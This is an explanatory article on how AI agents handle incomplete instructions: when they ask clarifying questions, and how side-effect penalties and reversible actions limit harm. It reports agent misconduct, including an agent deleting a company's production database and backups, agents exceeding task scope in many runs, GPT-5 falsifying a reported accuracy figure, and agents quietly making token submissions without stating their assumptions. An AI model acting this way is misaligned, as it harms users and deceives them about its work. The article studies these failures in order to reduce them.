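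Yang and colleagues then had a search program choose which requirements to state, scoring each prompt on all the requirements, including the unstated ones. The selected prompts did 3.8% better on average and were 41% to 45% shorter. This supports leaving out requirements that would not change the work, as in step 3 above. If a company will reuse a prompt, it makes sense to keep the omitted requirements on a separate list and test them again after each update.

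These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may cope better with long lists. The agents Huang and colleagues tested obeyed the constraints in 98.7% of runs when given full instructions. The newer models in Zhang and Coston's study did no worse with the most detailed guidance than with less. But neither study varied the number of requirements up to 19, so they don't show how much the limit has changed. The rewritten customer request contains about eight instructions.

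### Stating it all at once

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared adding requirements bit by bit, as many prompt writers do, with giving the whole instruction at the start. The researchers took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message.

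The user asked in one instruction how long Jay would take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and supplied the numbers later. A model that answered before receiving the melting rate would give three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

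Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction was split over several messages. When the same pieces were listed in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction explains little of the loss. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting the instruction over just two messages was enough to lower performance.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Performance in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to offer complete answers too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely on their earlier answers. If the same happens with a missing metric, naming the metric at the start would work better than correcting the tool after it has built something.

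They also tried repeating the information. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, repeating the earlier pieces in each message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece at a time, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

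The final message recovered about half of the loss. Minimizing the randomness of the models' output helped little when the instruction arrived in pieces.

The simulated user only supplied the next piece of information, whereas a real one could point out a mistake. But every conversation included everything the model needed, and on most tasks one counted as a success if any of the model's attempts was correct. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may lose less performance.

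GPT-4o scored 76.6 when the final message of a conversation contained all the pieces, and 90.9 when a single message contained the same pieces with no earlier conversation. A user who has worked out the requirements by trial and error will therefore probably get a better result by putting them all in the first message of a new conversation.

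## Getting the tool to ask before it commits

Even a careful request can leave out a preference that the user hasn't thought about. A tool can still avoid the wrong work by asking, but each question takes up the user's time. Asking is worthwhile if the expected loss from guessing is greater than the cost of the interruption:

p · L > c

Here p is the probability that the tool's guess is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong guess, and c is the loss from asking. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a tool has guessed the wrong metric, and a wrong guess leads to 60 minutes of rework. Guessing loses 18 minutes on average, so a question that takes five minutes saves 13. If the tool wrongly puts the chance at 5%, it computes an expected loss of three minutes, which is less than the five a question takes, so it doesn't ask. With these numbers, it should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above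 5/60, or about 8%.

The calculation assumes that the user's answer settles the matter and that someone would notice a wrong guess. If nobody notices, the loss is whatever harm comes from relying on the result, rather than an hour of rework.

When there are several possible metrics, the value of asking which one the user wants is:

V = Σ_M p(M | x) · [u(a_M, M) − u(a₀, M)]

As before, p(M | x) is the probability of metric M given the request, and u scores a piece of work on that metric. The best work for metric M is a_M, and a₀ is what the tool would produce without asking. With the probabilities and scores used earlier for the customer request, V is 0.07 if the tool would otherwise return Model B and 0.50 if it would return Model A, so asking is about seven times as valuable with the worse default.

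A question can also reveal a lot about the user without being worth asking. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would tell the agent something new but wouldn't help it choose, whereas asking when the user has to arrive would.

### When the target or metric is missing

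Stoisser and colleagues built Ambig-DS to test whether agents notice when a modelling task lacks a prediction target or a metric. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and made a second version of each task that left out either the target or the metric. They scored both versions using the original target and metric.

In 51 tasks, they hid which column the agent should predict. They renamed that column "val_1" or "val_2", gave the other name to a decoy column, and removed any wording that identified the right one. They made the decoy by reassigning the real target's values to different rows, in an order based on features only weakly related to the target. They then added noise so that a model could predict the two columns about equally well, although the match was poor in a few tasks. Language models that tried to pick out the real target were right 55% to 63% of the time, which is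 not clearly better than chance on so few tasks.

In another 61 tasks, they hid only the metric, as in the cactus example. A person and a language model checked that each altered task had at least two reasonable readings and that the choice between them would affect the work.

Five agents, all in the same harness, attempted the full version of the tasks, the altered version with nobody to ask, and the altered version with the option of asking one question. In the last condition, the agent could look through the data but not start modelling before it asked its question, which could be up to 50 words long. A language model that had the missing information answered truthfully, but only what the agent had literally asked.

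The table shows the percentage of runs on altered tasks that ended in each kind of failure, first without the option to ask and then with it. A token submission is one with no real modelling, such as a file that gives the same prediction for every case.

| Agent | Wrong target | Wrong metric | Token submission (metric hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 → 2 | 5 → 0 | 11 → 11 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47 → 18 | 13 → 0 | 49 → 46 |
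| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59 → 4 | 18 → 0 | 21 → 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 → 4 | 13 → 3 | 33 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 → 24 | 11 → 0 | 8 → 11 |

When agents could not ask questions, they submitted predictions for the wrong target in 39% to 63% of runs. When the metric was hidden, 16% to 62% of runs failed silently because the agent either used the wrong metric or made a token submission.

An agent choosing between two equally plausible columns should be wrong about half the time, so the errors themselves don't show bad judgement. The problem is that the agents rarely told the user they had made a choice. They couldn't ask questions in that condition, but they could have written "I assumed val_1; tell me if you meant val_2." At most 4% of any agent's final answers included a statement like this.

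When the target was hidden, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly mentioned the gap in its reasoning or code in 64% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 30%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 2%. When the metric was hidden, four of the five agents never mentioned the gap, and Gemini 3 Flash gave only a vague hint of it in 9% of runs. A standing instruction to report any ambiguity the agent notices might therefore help with a missing target, but it would do little for a missing metric because the agents rarely seem to notice one.

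On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 on tasks with a stated target, 0.32 with the target hidden and 0.52 when it could ask. Hiding the metric lowered the agents' scores by 0.04 to 0.09, and asking a question recovered nearly all of that loss. But asking barely reduced token submissions for any agent except Claude Haiku 4.5, so most of those submissions probably had a cause other than the hidden metric.

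One failure came in a task about bicycle rentals, where the original data listed casual riders, registered riders and their total. Gemini 3 Flash treated val_1 and val_2 as the two kinds of rider and predicted their sum, but val_1 was already the total and val_2 was the decoy. The agent's score fell from 0.937 to 0.692, and returned to 0.937 when it could ask.

The other task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. The hidden metric measured how well the requests were ranked by probability of success, but Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted only yes-or-no predictions. It scored 0.340, compared with 0.589 on the full version and 0.609 after asking.

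### Telling agents to ask more or less

Stoisser and colleagues also tried two instructions about asking questions. The permissive one told the agent that it could ask one question or write "NONE". The strict one added that it should ask only if it could not solve the task from the prompt and data, and that unnecessary questions would count against it. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks on which the agent asked a question, first when the information was missing and then when it was present. An ideal agent would score 100 / 0.

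| Agent | Target, permissive | Target, strict | Metric, permissive | Metric, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |

Under the permissive instruction, most agents asked questions almost regardless of whether anything was missing. The needless questions were often about style, and such questions accounted for 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour on tasks with a stated target. Agents also asked for modelling advice or for information already in the prompt. Under the strict instruction, three of the five agents almost never asked about a missing metric.

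In the asking rule, the strict instruction raises c, the penalty for asking a question, but doesn't improve the agent's estimate of p. An agent that thinks its default metric is almost certainly right won't ask under any instruction that raises c. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a partial exception. Under the strict instruction, it asked about 94% of missing targets and 70% of missing metrics, and never asked when nothing was missing.

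These percentages don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary work, because Stoisser and colleagues created the gaps deliberately, in a modest number of competition-style tasks, and studied only two kinds of omission. They took the target and metric tasks from different benchmarks, so the results don't show which omission does more harm. In the altered target tasks, they also replaced the names of the other columns with codes, which may explain part of the drop in scores and why asking did not fully reverse it. Real users may answer less reliably than the model that answered questions in the study, but they can also answer more than one.

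### Using disagreement as a warning

Agents are poor at judging when to ask, so some researchers have tried to infer when a question is needed from the agents' behaviour. They usually have a model write several programs for the same request, then run the programs on the same inputs. If the programs behave differently, the request was probably unclear. ClarifyGPT, a method from 2024, uses these differences to decide whether to ask the user a question and what to ask.

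Repeated sampling fails to reveal an assumption if the model makes the same one every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls this "semantic collapse". One of its examples is a request for a function that returns the largest value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote functions that returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal. The intended answer was the largest whole number, but repeated sampling didn't reveal the mismatch.

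Richter and Papadakis treat two programs P and P′ as the same if they give the same output for every input x in a test set T:

P(x) = P′(x) for all x in T

One study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on versions of the 378 short Python tasks in the MBPP benchmark that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. With ten samples per task, all ten programs behaved alike on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. With 25 samples, all the programs still behaved alike on 23.8% to 61.6% of the tasks.

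On 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, all ten programs behaved alike and were wrong, compared with 10% to 16% of the original tasks. Disagreement still increased on average when requests were unclear, so it remains a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a request is clear.

Simple probability explains part of the problem. If a model would choose a different reading with probability ε, the chance that k samples all miss it is (1 − ε)^k. To bring that chance down to δ requires:

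k = log δ / log(1 − ε)

Ten matching samples rule out, with 95% confidence, only alternatives that the model would choose more than about 26% of the time. Lowering that threshold to 1% takes about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would raise the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 378 tasks from about $13 to more than $391.

They also simulated ClarifyGPT's procedure with GPT-4.1-mini. Whenever the sampled programs disagreed, the model generated a question, and another language model that had access to the intended program answered it. This continued until the programs agreed.

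| Flaw in the request | Correct without questions | Correct after questions | Wrong with no question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 23.0% |
| Incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 32.3% |
| Contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 49.7% |

The model solved 75.8% of the original tasks, so the questions recovered less than half of the loss. The questions could cover only differences among the programs. If two programs shared a basic misunderstanding but treated an empty list differently, the model would ask about empty lists, and the answer could make the programs agree without making them correct. After one round of questions, the share of tasks with uniformly wrong programs had risen to between 37.3% and 76.5%.

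The simulated user and the deliberately damaged requests limit how far these figures generalize. On HumanEval, another set of short tasks, the same procedure raised the success rate from 71.4% to 82.9%, 1.2 percentage points below the rate for the original requests. Richter and Papadakis attribute the smaller losses there to the examples of inputs and outputs in the task descriptions. Users can provide the same help by including an example or two when they ask for code.

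### Testing whether an answer would matter

Disagreement also produces false alarms, because programs can differ when one of them simply has a bug. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, avoid relying on spontaneous disagreement by starting from the question. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers. It keeps looking until two rounds in a row produce nothing new or it reaches a set limit.
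2. It removes questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour, and questions that the request already answers. To remove one as already answered, it has to cite the text that settles it.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other. It runs all six on the same inputs, of which there are at least seven.
4. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, most programs for one answer agree on one output and most programs for the other answer agree on a different one.
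5. It asks the remaining questions one at a time, up to a limit of five, and uses the replies to drop any that no longer matter.

For the list task, the model might ask whether decimals count. Given a list containing 3, 4.5 and a word, programs that include decimals would return 4.5 and the others would return 3, so the question would pass. This could work even if the model always included decimals by default, but the model would still have to think of the question.

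Fang and colleagues tested this on 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 complete ones. Each underspecified task came with a list of key questions that the model should ask. The table gives averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model could ask up to five questions per task.

| Method | Questions asked that were key | Key questions that the model asked |
|---|---|---|
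| Prompt the model to ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Add a second agent that decides when to ask (Ask-or-Assume) | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| Ask when programs disagree (ClarifyGPT) | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| Test whether answers matter (CONTRA) | 45.4% | 38.0% |

CONTRA did best on both measures but still missed more than 60% of the key questions. Its better questions improved the final programs only slightly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.3% of CONTRA's final programs on underspecified tasks were correct, compared with 56.1% when the researchers simply prompted the model to ask or write code. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 64.6% and 62.5%. The models may have guessed many of the answers correctly without asking, or failed to implement what they learned.

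Existing coding tools asked even less. With the Qwen3.8-27B model, Claude Code asked 6.3% of the key questions and OpenHands, another harness, asked 8.4%, compared with 20.7% for CONTRA. OpenHands also asked unnecessary questions on 32.5% of fully specified tasks, compared with 5% for both Claude Code and CONTRA.

This checking requires a lot of extra computation. Testing a question only when the model is about to ask it cut the number of questions tested by 66% to 96%. Overall question quality changed little for three of the four models but fell considerably for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

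### Training an agent to ask

CLEAT, the method from the paper with the flight example, trains an agent to recognise when a question will help. During training, it repeatedly stops at the same point in a conversation, with the same simulated user and the same hidden goal. It lets the agent carry on several times as usual, and several times after asking a particular question z. The estimated value of the question is the difference in average results:

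ĝ(h, z) = average result after asking z − average result without it

Here h is the conversation so far. If the agent scores 0.8 on average after asking about a travel date and 0.6 otherwise, the question is worth 0.2. A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict these values. In use, it picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is positive. The agent learns from the same runs, so it also gets better at using the answers.

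The comparison is with what this particular agent would have done otherwise, like a₀ in the formula for V. Because that behavior changes during training, CLEAT keeps collecting new comparisons. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller after its initial training, results fell by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points across the six settings they tested. They also tried guiding the training runs towards questions that revealed the most about the user, but this did worse than no guidance in two of the settings.

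With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten main settings. In a travel-planning test it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative and 26.7% for the untrained model. Another test measured whether the agent asked about incomplete requests and went ahead with complete ones. The agent trained with CLEAT was right 84.0% of the time, versus 77.5% for the best alternative. Some other gains were too small to distinguish from chance, including one of less than a percentage point in telecom customer service.

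The agent could also ask a useful question and still leave other gaps. In one set of requests with missing information, it covered every required point only 34.9% of the time. All the users were simulated, and the training depends on replaying the same conversation many times, which is hard to do with real people. A positive predicted value justifies a question only if the score accounts for the user's time. CLEAT includes whatever penalties a benchmark specifies, so a developer would have to add a realistic penalty for that time.

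### Asking in one message and understanding the reply

How an agent spreads its questions over a conversation also affects c. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removed the goal from programming tasks, removed technical details, or replaced exact terms with vague ones, then tested eleven agents with a scripted user. GPT5-Coder resolved 95.1% of the missing technical details, taking an average of 1.5 turns for each. Qwen2.5-Coder resolved 64.3% and took 2.4 turns.

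The difference came partly from how the models grouped their questions. If a task left out both the sort order and the data type, GPT5-Coder tended to ask about both in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask about the data type, wait for the reply, and only then ask about the sort order.

All eleven agents in this test were instructed to seek clarification, and their first replies covered 77% to 87% of the key points about the user's goal. This suggests that many agents can ask sensible questions when told to, but the results don't show how often they would ask unprompted.

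Vague terms lowered GPT-4o's success rate the most when it had to write code without asking questions. It solved 89.0% of tasks with full information, 10.4% when technical details were missing, 9.8% when the goal was missing, and 6.7% when terms were vague. Words like "fast" and "clean up" seem to specify a measure of success, so a tool may not treat them as gaps. The size of the drop suggests that the altered requests left out more than people usually do.

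Getting an answer doesn't guarantee that the agent has understood it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on real software jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, where clients had paid at least $4,000 for each job. An agent began with an incomplete request and questioned a simulated client until it was ready to build the software, which it then had to do without further contact. It also answered questions about what the client wanted, in a separate run from the same conversation so that the questions could not influence the software.

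GPT-6 Astra did best among nine models. Its answers about the requirements earned 87.5% of the available marks, but only 67% of its programs passed all their tests, compared with 39% to 63% for the other models. Models that understood the requirements better also tended to build better software (correlation 0.89), although a more capable model would probably do better at both.

The real conversations between clients and freelancers give some support for asking early. Of the requirements that were missing from the initial request but came up later, an average of 69% came up in the first quarter of the recorded conversation. The rest came up after that, so a tool should still be able to ask once it has started work. Ambig-SWE, an earlier benchmark, allows something like this in a simpler setting, where agents fix problems in existing software and can question a simulated version of the person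 who reported them.

### Settings for everyday work

A user can't easily improve an agent's estimate of p, but can give it a rule for asking some questions that relies on something easier to check. An instruction such as "If I haven't named a metric, ask me for one" requires the agent only to see whether the request contains a metric. The agent will sometimes ask needlessly, when every reasonable metric would give the same result. In the earlier example, a needless question would waste five minutes, while a wrong guess would waste an hour.

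A question budget keeps the total cost down and makes the tool choose. Suppose that interrupting the user costs four minutes, plus one minute for each question in the message. For the customer request, the tool might consider these questions (the numbers are invented):

| Question | Chance of a wrong guess | Rework | Expected loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How will you judge the model? | 50% | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
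| Does "leave" mean closing the account? | 20% | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Should the list be in order of name or risk? | 30% | 2 minutes | 0.6 minutes |

Asking about the metric and the meaning of "leave" in one message takes six minutes, instead of ten minutes in two messages, and avoids an expected loss of 42 minutes. Asking about the order of the list isn't worth even one extra minute, so the tool should choose an order and mention it.

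If the limit on questions is too low, the tool will leave out useful ones. In the CONTRA experiments, the full set of questions that passed the tests included 50.2% of the key questions, but only 21.6% of the set was key. When the method chose at most five of these to ask, it included only 38.0% of the key questions, but 45.4% of the ones it chose were key. Two or three questions may be enough for a short task, but a project that will take weeks justifies more.

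A user could put the following in a tool's standing instructions:

> Before you start, check whether I have said what result I want and how I will judge it. If I haven't, and different answers would lead to different work, ask me. Ask up to three questions in one message, most important first. For each, give the options and say which you would choose. Don't ask about style or about anything you can find in the files. If you can't reach me, use your best guess and list your assumptions at the top of the result.

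None of these studies tested this wording. It differs from the permissive and strict instructions in Ambig-DS mainly by naming what the agent should check. The user should also make sure that the harness lets the agent pause for a reply.

When nobody can answer, as when the agent runs overnight, the agent should explain in its note on assumptions what the request left open, what it chose and what else the user might have meant. For the customer model, it could write: "You didn't name a metric. I chose the model with the highest accuracy, which flags nobody. If you want to save money on customers who might leave, I need the cost of a call and the value of keeping a customer."

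Agents seldom write notes like this unprompted. Fang and colleagues turned their method into an add-on for Claude Code that reviews the finished work and reports the choices the agent made. They tried it on 40 small changes to real software. The share of decisions in the agent's final replies that came with all three pieces of information rose from 2.9% without the add-on to 46.3% with it. Of the 262 decisions the add-on identified, 116 came only from its separate review of the code, not from the agent's own account.

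One of their demonstrations began with a request to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a software library. The agent did so and reported the work complete. The add-on then flagged that Brotli support needed a later version of another package than the library itself required. Users with the older version would not get Brotli, even though the documentation now described it. The request had not specified whether to require the newer version, warn those users or accept the difference. The coding cost $0.47 and took 40 seconds. The add-on's report and a background test added $0.23, and the report appeared about a minute and a half after the agent finished.

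## Limiting what an agent does when its instructions are incomplete

An agent may fail to ask about a gap in its instructions, or may have nobody to ask, so the user also needs to limit how much harm a wrong guess can do. If a tool only writes answers, the user can discard a bad one, but an agent may have deleted files or sent emails before the user sees anything.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working in a staging environment, a copy of a system for trying out changes. The user meant it to stay there, but nothing in the instructions enforced this. The agent deleted the company's production database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on the system.

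Agents often act as if finishing the task were the whole objective. Suppose an agent can fix a fault by restarting one program, which works 90% of the time, or by restarting a server that ten other teams use, which works 95% of the time. If only finishing counts, it should restart the server. The interruption to the other teams doesn't affect the choice unless the user mentions it or the agent considers it unprompted. The theorem on omitted attributes describes the extreme form of this problem. In AM-BENCH, every run that completed a task with its constraints missing broke at least one of those constraints.

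### Three tests of incomplete instructions

Ji and colleagues wrote 69 tasks like those engineers do when running software systems, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. They varied the wording of each request in three ways: how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system. This gave 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts. The environment and the correct action stayed the same across all versions of a task.

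They ran five combinations of model and harness with confirmations switched off and compared the system before and after each run. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. The table gives percentages of all runs. "Stopped without asking" means the agent only analysed the problem, made a plan or reported a trial run.

| Harness and model | Acted safely | Overstepped | Asked | Refused | Stopped without asking |
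|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 0.2 | 18.6 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 25.7 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

The agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. When they didn't act, they either asked a question or left the task undone without asking one. They almost never refused.

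An unclear target reduced safety the most. Among runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were safe when the request named the target exactly, but only 8.6% were safe when the target was vaguest, described by a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several candidates. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the safe share from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

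Most of these prompts were vague by design, so the rates don't predict how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The Anthropic and OpenAI models were also small, and larger models may overstep less often.

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. They wrote 90 tasks: 30 with ambiguous requests, 30 with requests that looked harmless until the agent saw the context, and 30 with contradictory or impossible goals. A language model judged whether each of nine models pursued the goal without regard to safety, feasibility or context. On average, the models did so in 80.8% of tasks and completed the undesired action in 41.3%. For the ambiguous requests, the figures were 74.0% and 42.6%.

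In one task, the user asked the agent to ensure that a proposal would be accepted. GPT-5 deleted the section on weaknesses and changed a reported accuracy from 37% to 95%, when it could have improved the grammar and style instead. The user didn't say that the results had to stay true, because few people would think to say it. In another task, the user left out the amount and the account for a bank transfer, and GPT-4.1 sent the checking account's entire balance of $2,350.

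Shayegani and colleagues kept only tasks that reliably produced this behaviour in pilot runs, and told the judge to flag doubtful cases, so 80.8% is not an estimate for everyday use. Most of the models also had standing instructions to try their best and not give up easily. Computer-Use-Preview was told that the user wouldn't be watching and didn't want requests for confirmation. These instructions encouraged agents to finish, so the model may not be solely responsible for the altered proposal.

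A reminder to consider safety, privacy and feasibility, and to reflect before each step, helped somewhat. On the ambiguous tasks, the rate of blind pursuit fell from 74.0% to 58.9%, and the rate of completed undesired actions fell from 42.6% to 29.2%. Claude Opus 4 improved far more than GPT-5, which completed slightly more undesired actions on these tasks with the reminder than without it. With a shorter version of the reminder, o4-mini wrote that a requested file permission was insecure and recommended a safer one, but then applied the insecure one. The study included no ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show how much the reminders reduce useful work.

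Some requirements go unstated because the user expects the agent to discover them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 such scenarios in a simulated iPhone. In one, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. The phone is playing in stereo with the balance far to the right, and neither person will hear the podcast properly unless the agent notices and changes both settings. Changing to mono also pauses playback, so the agent has to start it again.

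A model passed a scenario only if it met every requirement, typically three to five. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios and met 72.7% of the requirements in an average scenario. In scenarios where a mistake could cause severe, irreversible harm, such as deleting files that had no backup, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass rate, 50.0%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model passed and at least one failed, so a typical request to a phone is probably easier. The agents also couldn't ask questions.

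Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs and found that agents often acted before gathering relevant information. Some didn't check the calendar for conflicts, and others changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. The agents could have found the missing information through the actions available to them, so they could have avoided some of these failures by checking first, without having to guess the user's wishes more accurately.

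### Treating the instruction as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a theoretical basis for caution before language-model agents existed. It treats a stated objective as evidence about the intended one. In its example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive through it. But on the maps she had in mind, which had no lava, a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour, so leaving it out is no evidence that she doesn't mind it.

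Let r̃ be the stated objective, r\* the intended one, and M̃ the situation the designer had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that work well in that situation:

P(r̃ | r\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · V(r̃, r\*, M̃))

V is the average true reward that an agent would earn in M̃ by pursuing r̃, and β represents how good the designer is at writing objectives. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible r\*. The agent draws a set of candidates R from these probabilities and picks the plan with the best worst case:

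a\* = argmax_a min_{r ∈ R} r(a)

Suppose an agent has a standing instruction to free as much space as it can in a project folder. The user wrote the instruction when the folder held only temporary files, but the folder now holds 40 GB of temporary files and 60 GB of raw data. One candidate objective gives one point per gigabyte freed. The other also subtracts 600 points if the agent deletes the raw data.

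| Plan | Free space | Free space but keep the raw data | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the temporary files | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Delete everything | 100 | 100 − 600 = −500 | −500 |

In the folder the user had in mind, both objectives give every plan the same score. The instruction is therefore equally likely under either objective, so it doesn't change the agent's initial odds. Under the worst-case rule, the agent deletes only the temporary files.

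An agent that maximised its average score might delete everything. If p is the probability that the user needs the raw data, deleting everything scores 100 − 600p points on average. This is more than 40 whenever p is below 10%, so an agent that estimated p at 5% would delete the data.

However, if p really is 5%, then 19 times out of 20 the cautious agent leaves behind 60 GB that the user would have been happy to have deleted. The cautious agent scores 40 points, and the agent that deletes everything averages 70. An agent that asked first would average 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 = 97 points, minus a penalty for asking.

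The worst-case rule also depends heavily on the list of candidates. If the agent thought that someone might badly need the temporary files, it would delete nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. They suggest using the remaining uncertainty to choose follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that asks the designer to compare possible reward functions. It substantially outperformed the original in the paper's tests.

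### Leaving things as they are

Inverse reward design needs a set of candidate objectives. Penalties on side effects avoid this by discouraging large changes in general. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) bases its penalty on which states the agent can still reach afterwards. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) instead considers how well the agent could still pursue other goals. Leaving out a scaling term, the agent maximises:

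R(a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(a) − Q_i(a₀)|

R(a) is the stated reward for action a. Q_i(a) is how well the agent could pursue another goal i after taking that action, a₀ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the folder example, the other goal could be to rerun an analysis on the raw data, with Q equal to 1 while the data exists and 0 once it is deleted. Deleting everything then scores 100 − λ, and deleting only the temporary files scores 40, so the agent keeps the data if λ is above 60. The formula doesn't determine λ, and if λ is too high the agent may do nothing useful. The other goals needn't resemble the user's real ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that agents with randomly generated goals behaved conservatively and still worked effectively.

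An agent can also infer people's preferences from how they have left their surroundings. In the main example in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), a robot enters a room with an unbroken vase in the middle. Few ways of moving around the room would have left the vase intact, so the person who lives there has probably been taking care to avoid it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the similar example of a carpet without footprints beside a well-used path.

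If someone has made the raw data in the project folder read-only, that suggests they want to keep it. But a user who asks for a clean-up wants some of the folder changed, and the agent still has to work out which parts to keep.

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from small simulated worlds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on a grid, where it avoided lava reliably when the robot could identify the terrain directly but did worse when the robot relied on a classifier that had never seen lava. The tests of both side-effect penalties also used grids. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended learning from the existing state to simulated robots. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied a penalty modelled on attainable utility to language-model agents, but to restrain a deliberately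 misaligned agent rather than to deal with incomplete instructions.

### Steps for limiting an agent

The theory and the agent studies support four practical steps, though none of the studies tested them together:

1. Have the agent look first, and make reversible changes before irreversible ones.
2. Give it only the access that the task needs.
3. Require confirmation before it deletes, publishes or sends anything.
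4. Give it a clear way to ask questions.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an agent's actions by whether someone can undo their effects on the outside world. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo. At the other extreme are actions that are impossible or impractical to undo. In the project folder, the agent could move the raw data to cheaper storage instead of deleting it. This would free the same 100 GB, and the user could get the data back.

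*Parallax* (2026) describes a system for changes that the agent has to make in place. The system saves a copy of the affected files or records before overwriting or deleting them. The system can't retrieve a sent email or a published message, so the paper recommends that a human approve these before they go out. The PocketOS agent deleted backups along with the database, so the copies should be stored where the agent can't change them.

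An agent that can undo its mistakes may even complete more work. In two small simulated environments, *Learning to Undo* (2025) reports over 99% fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions, and about 55% to 66% more reward than a standard learning method. However, undoing a step is easy in a simulation and often difficult in business software.

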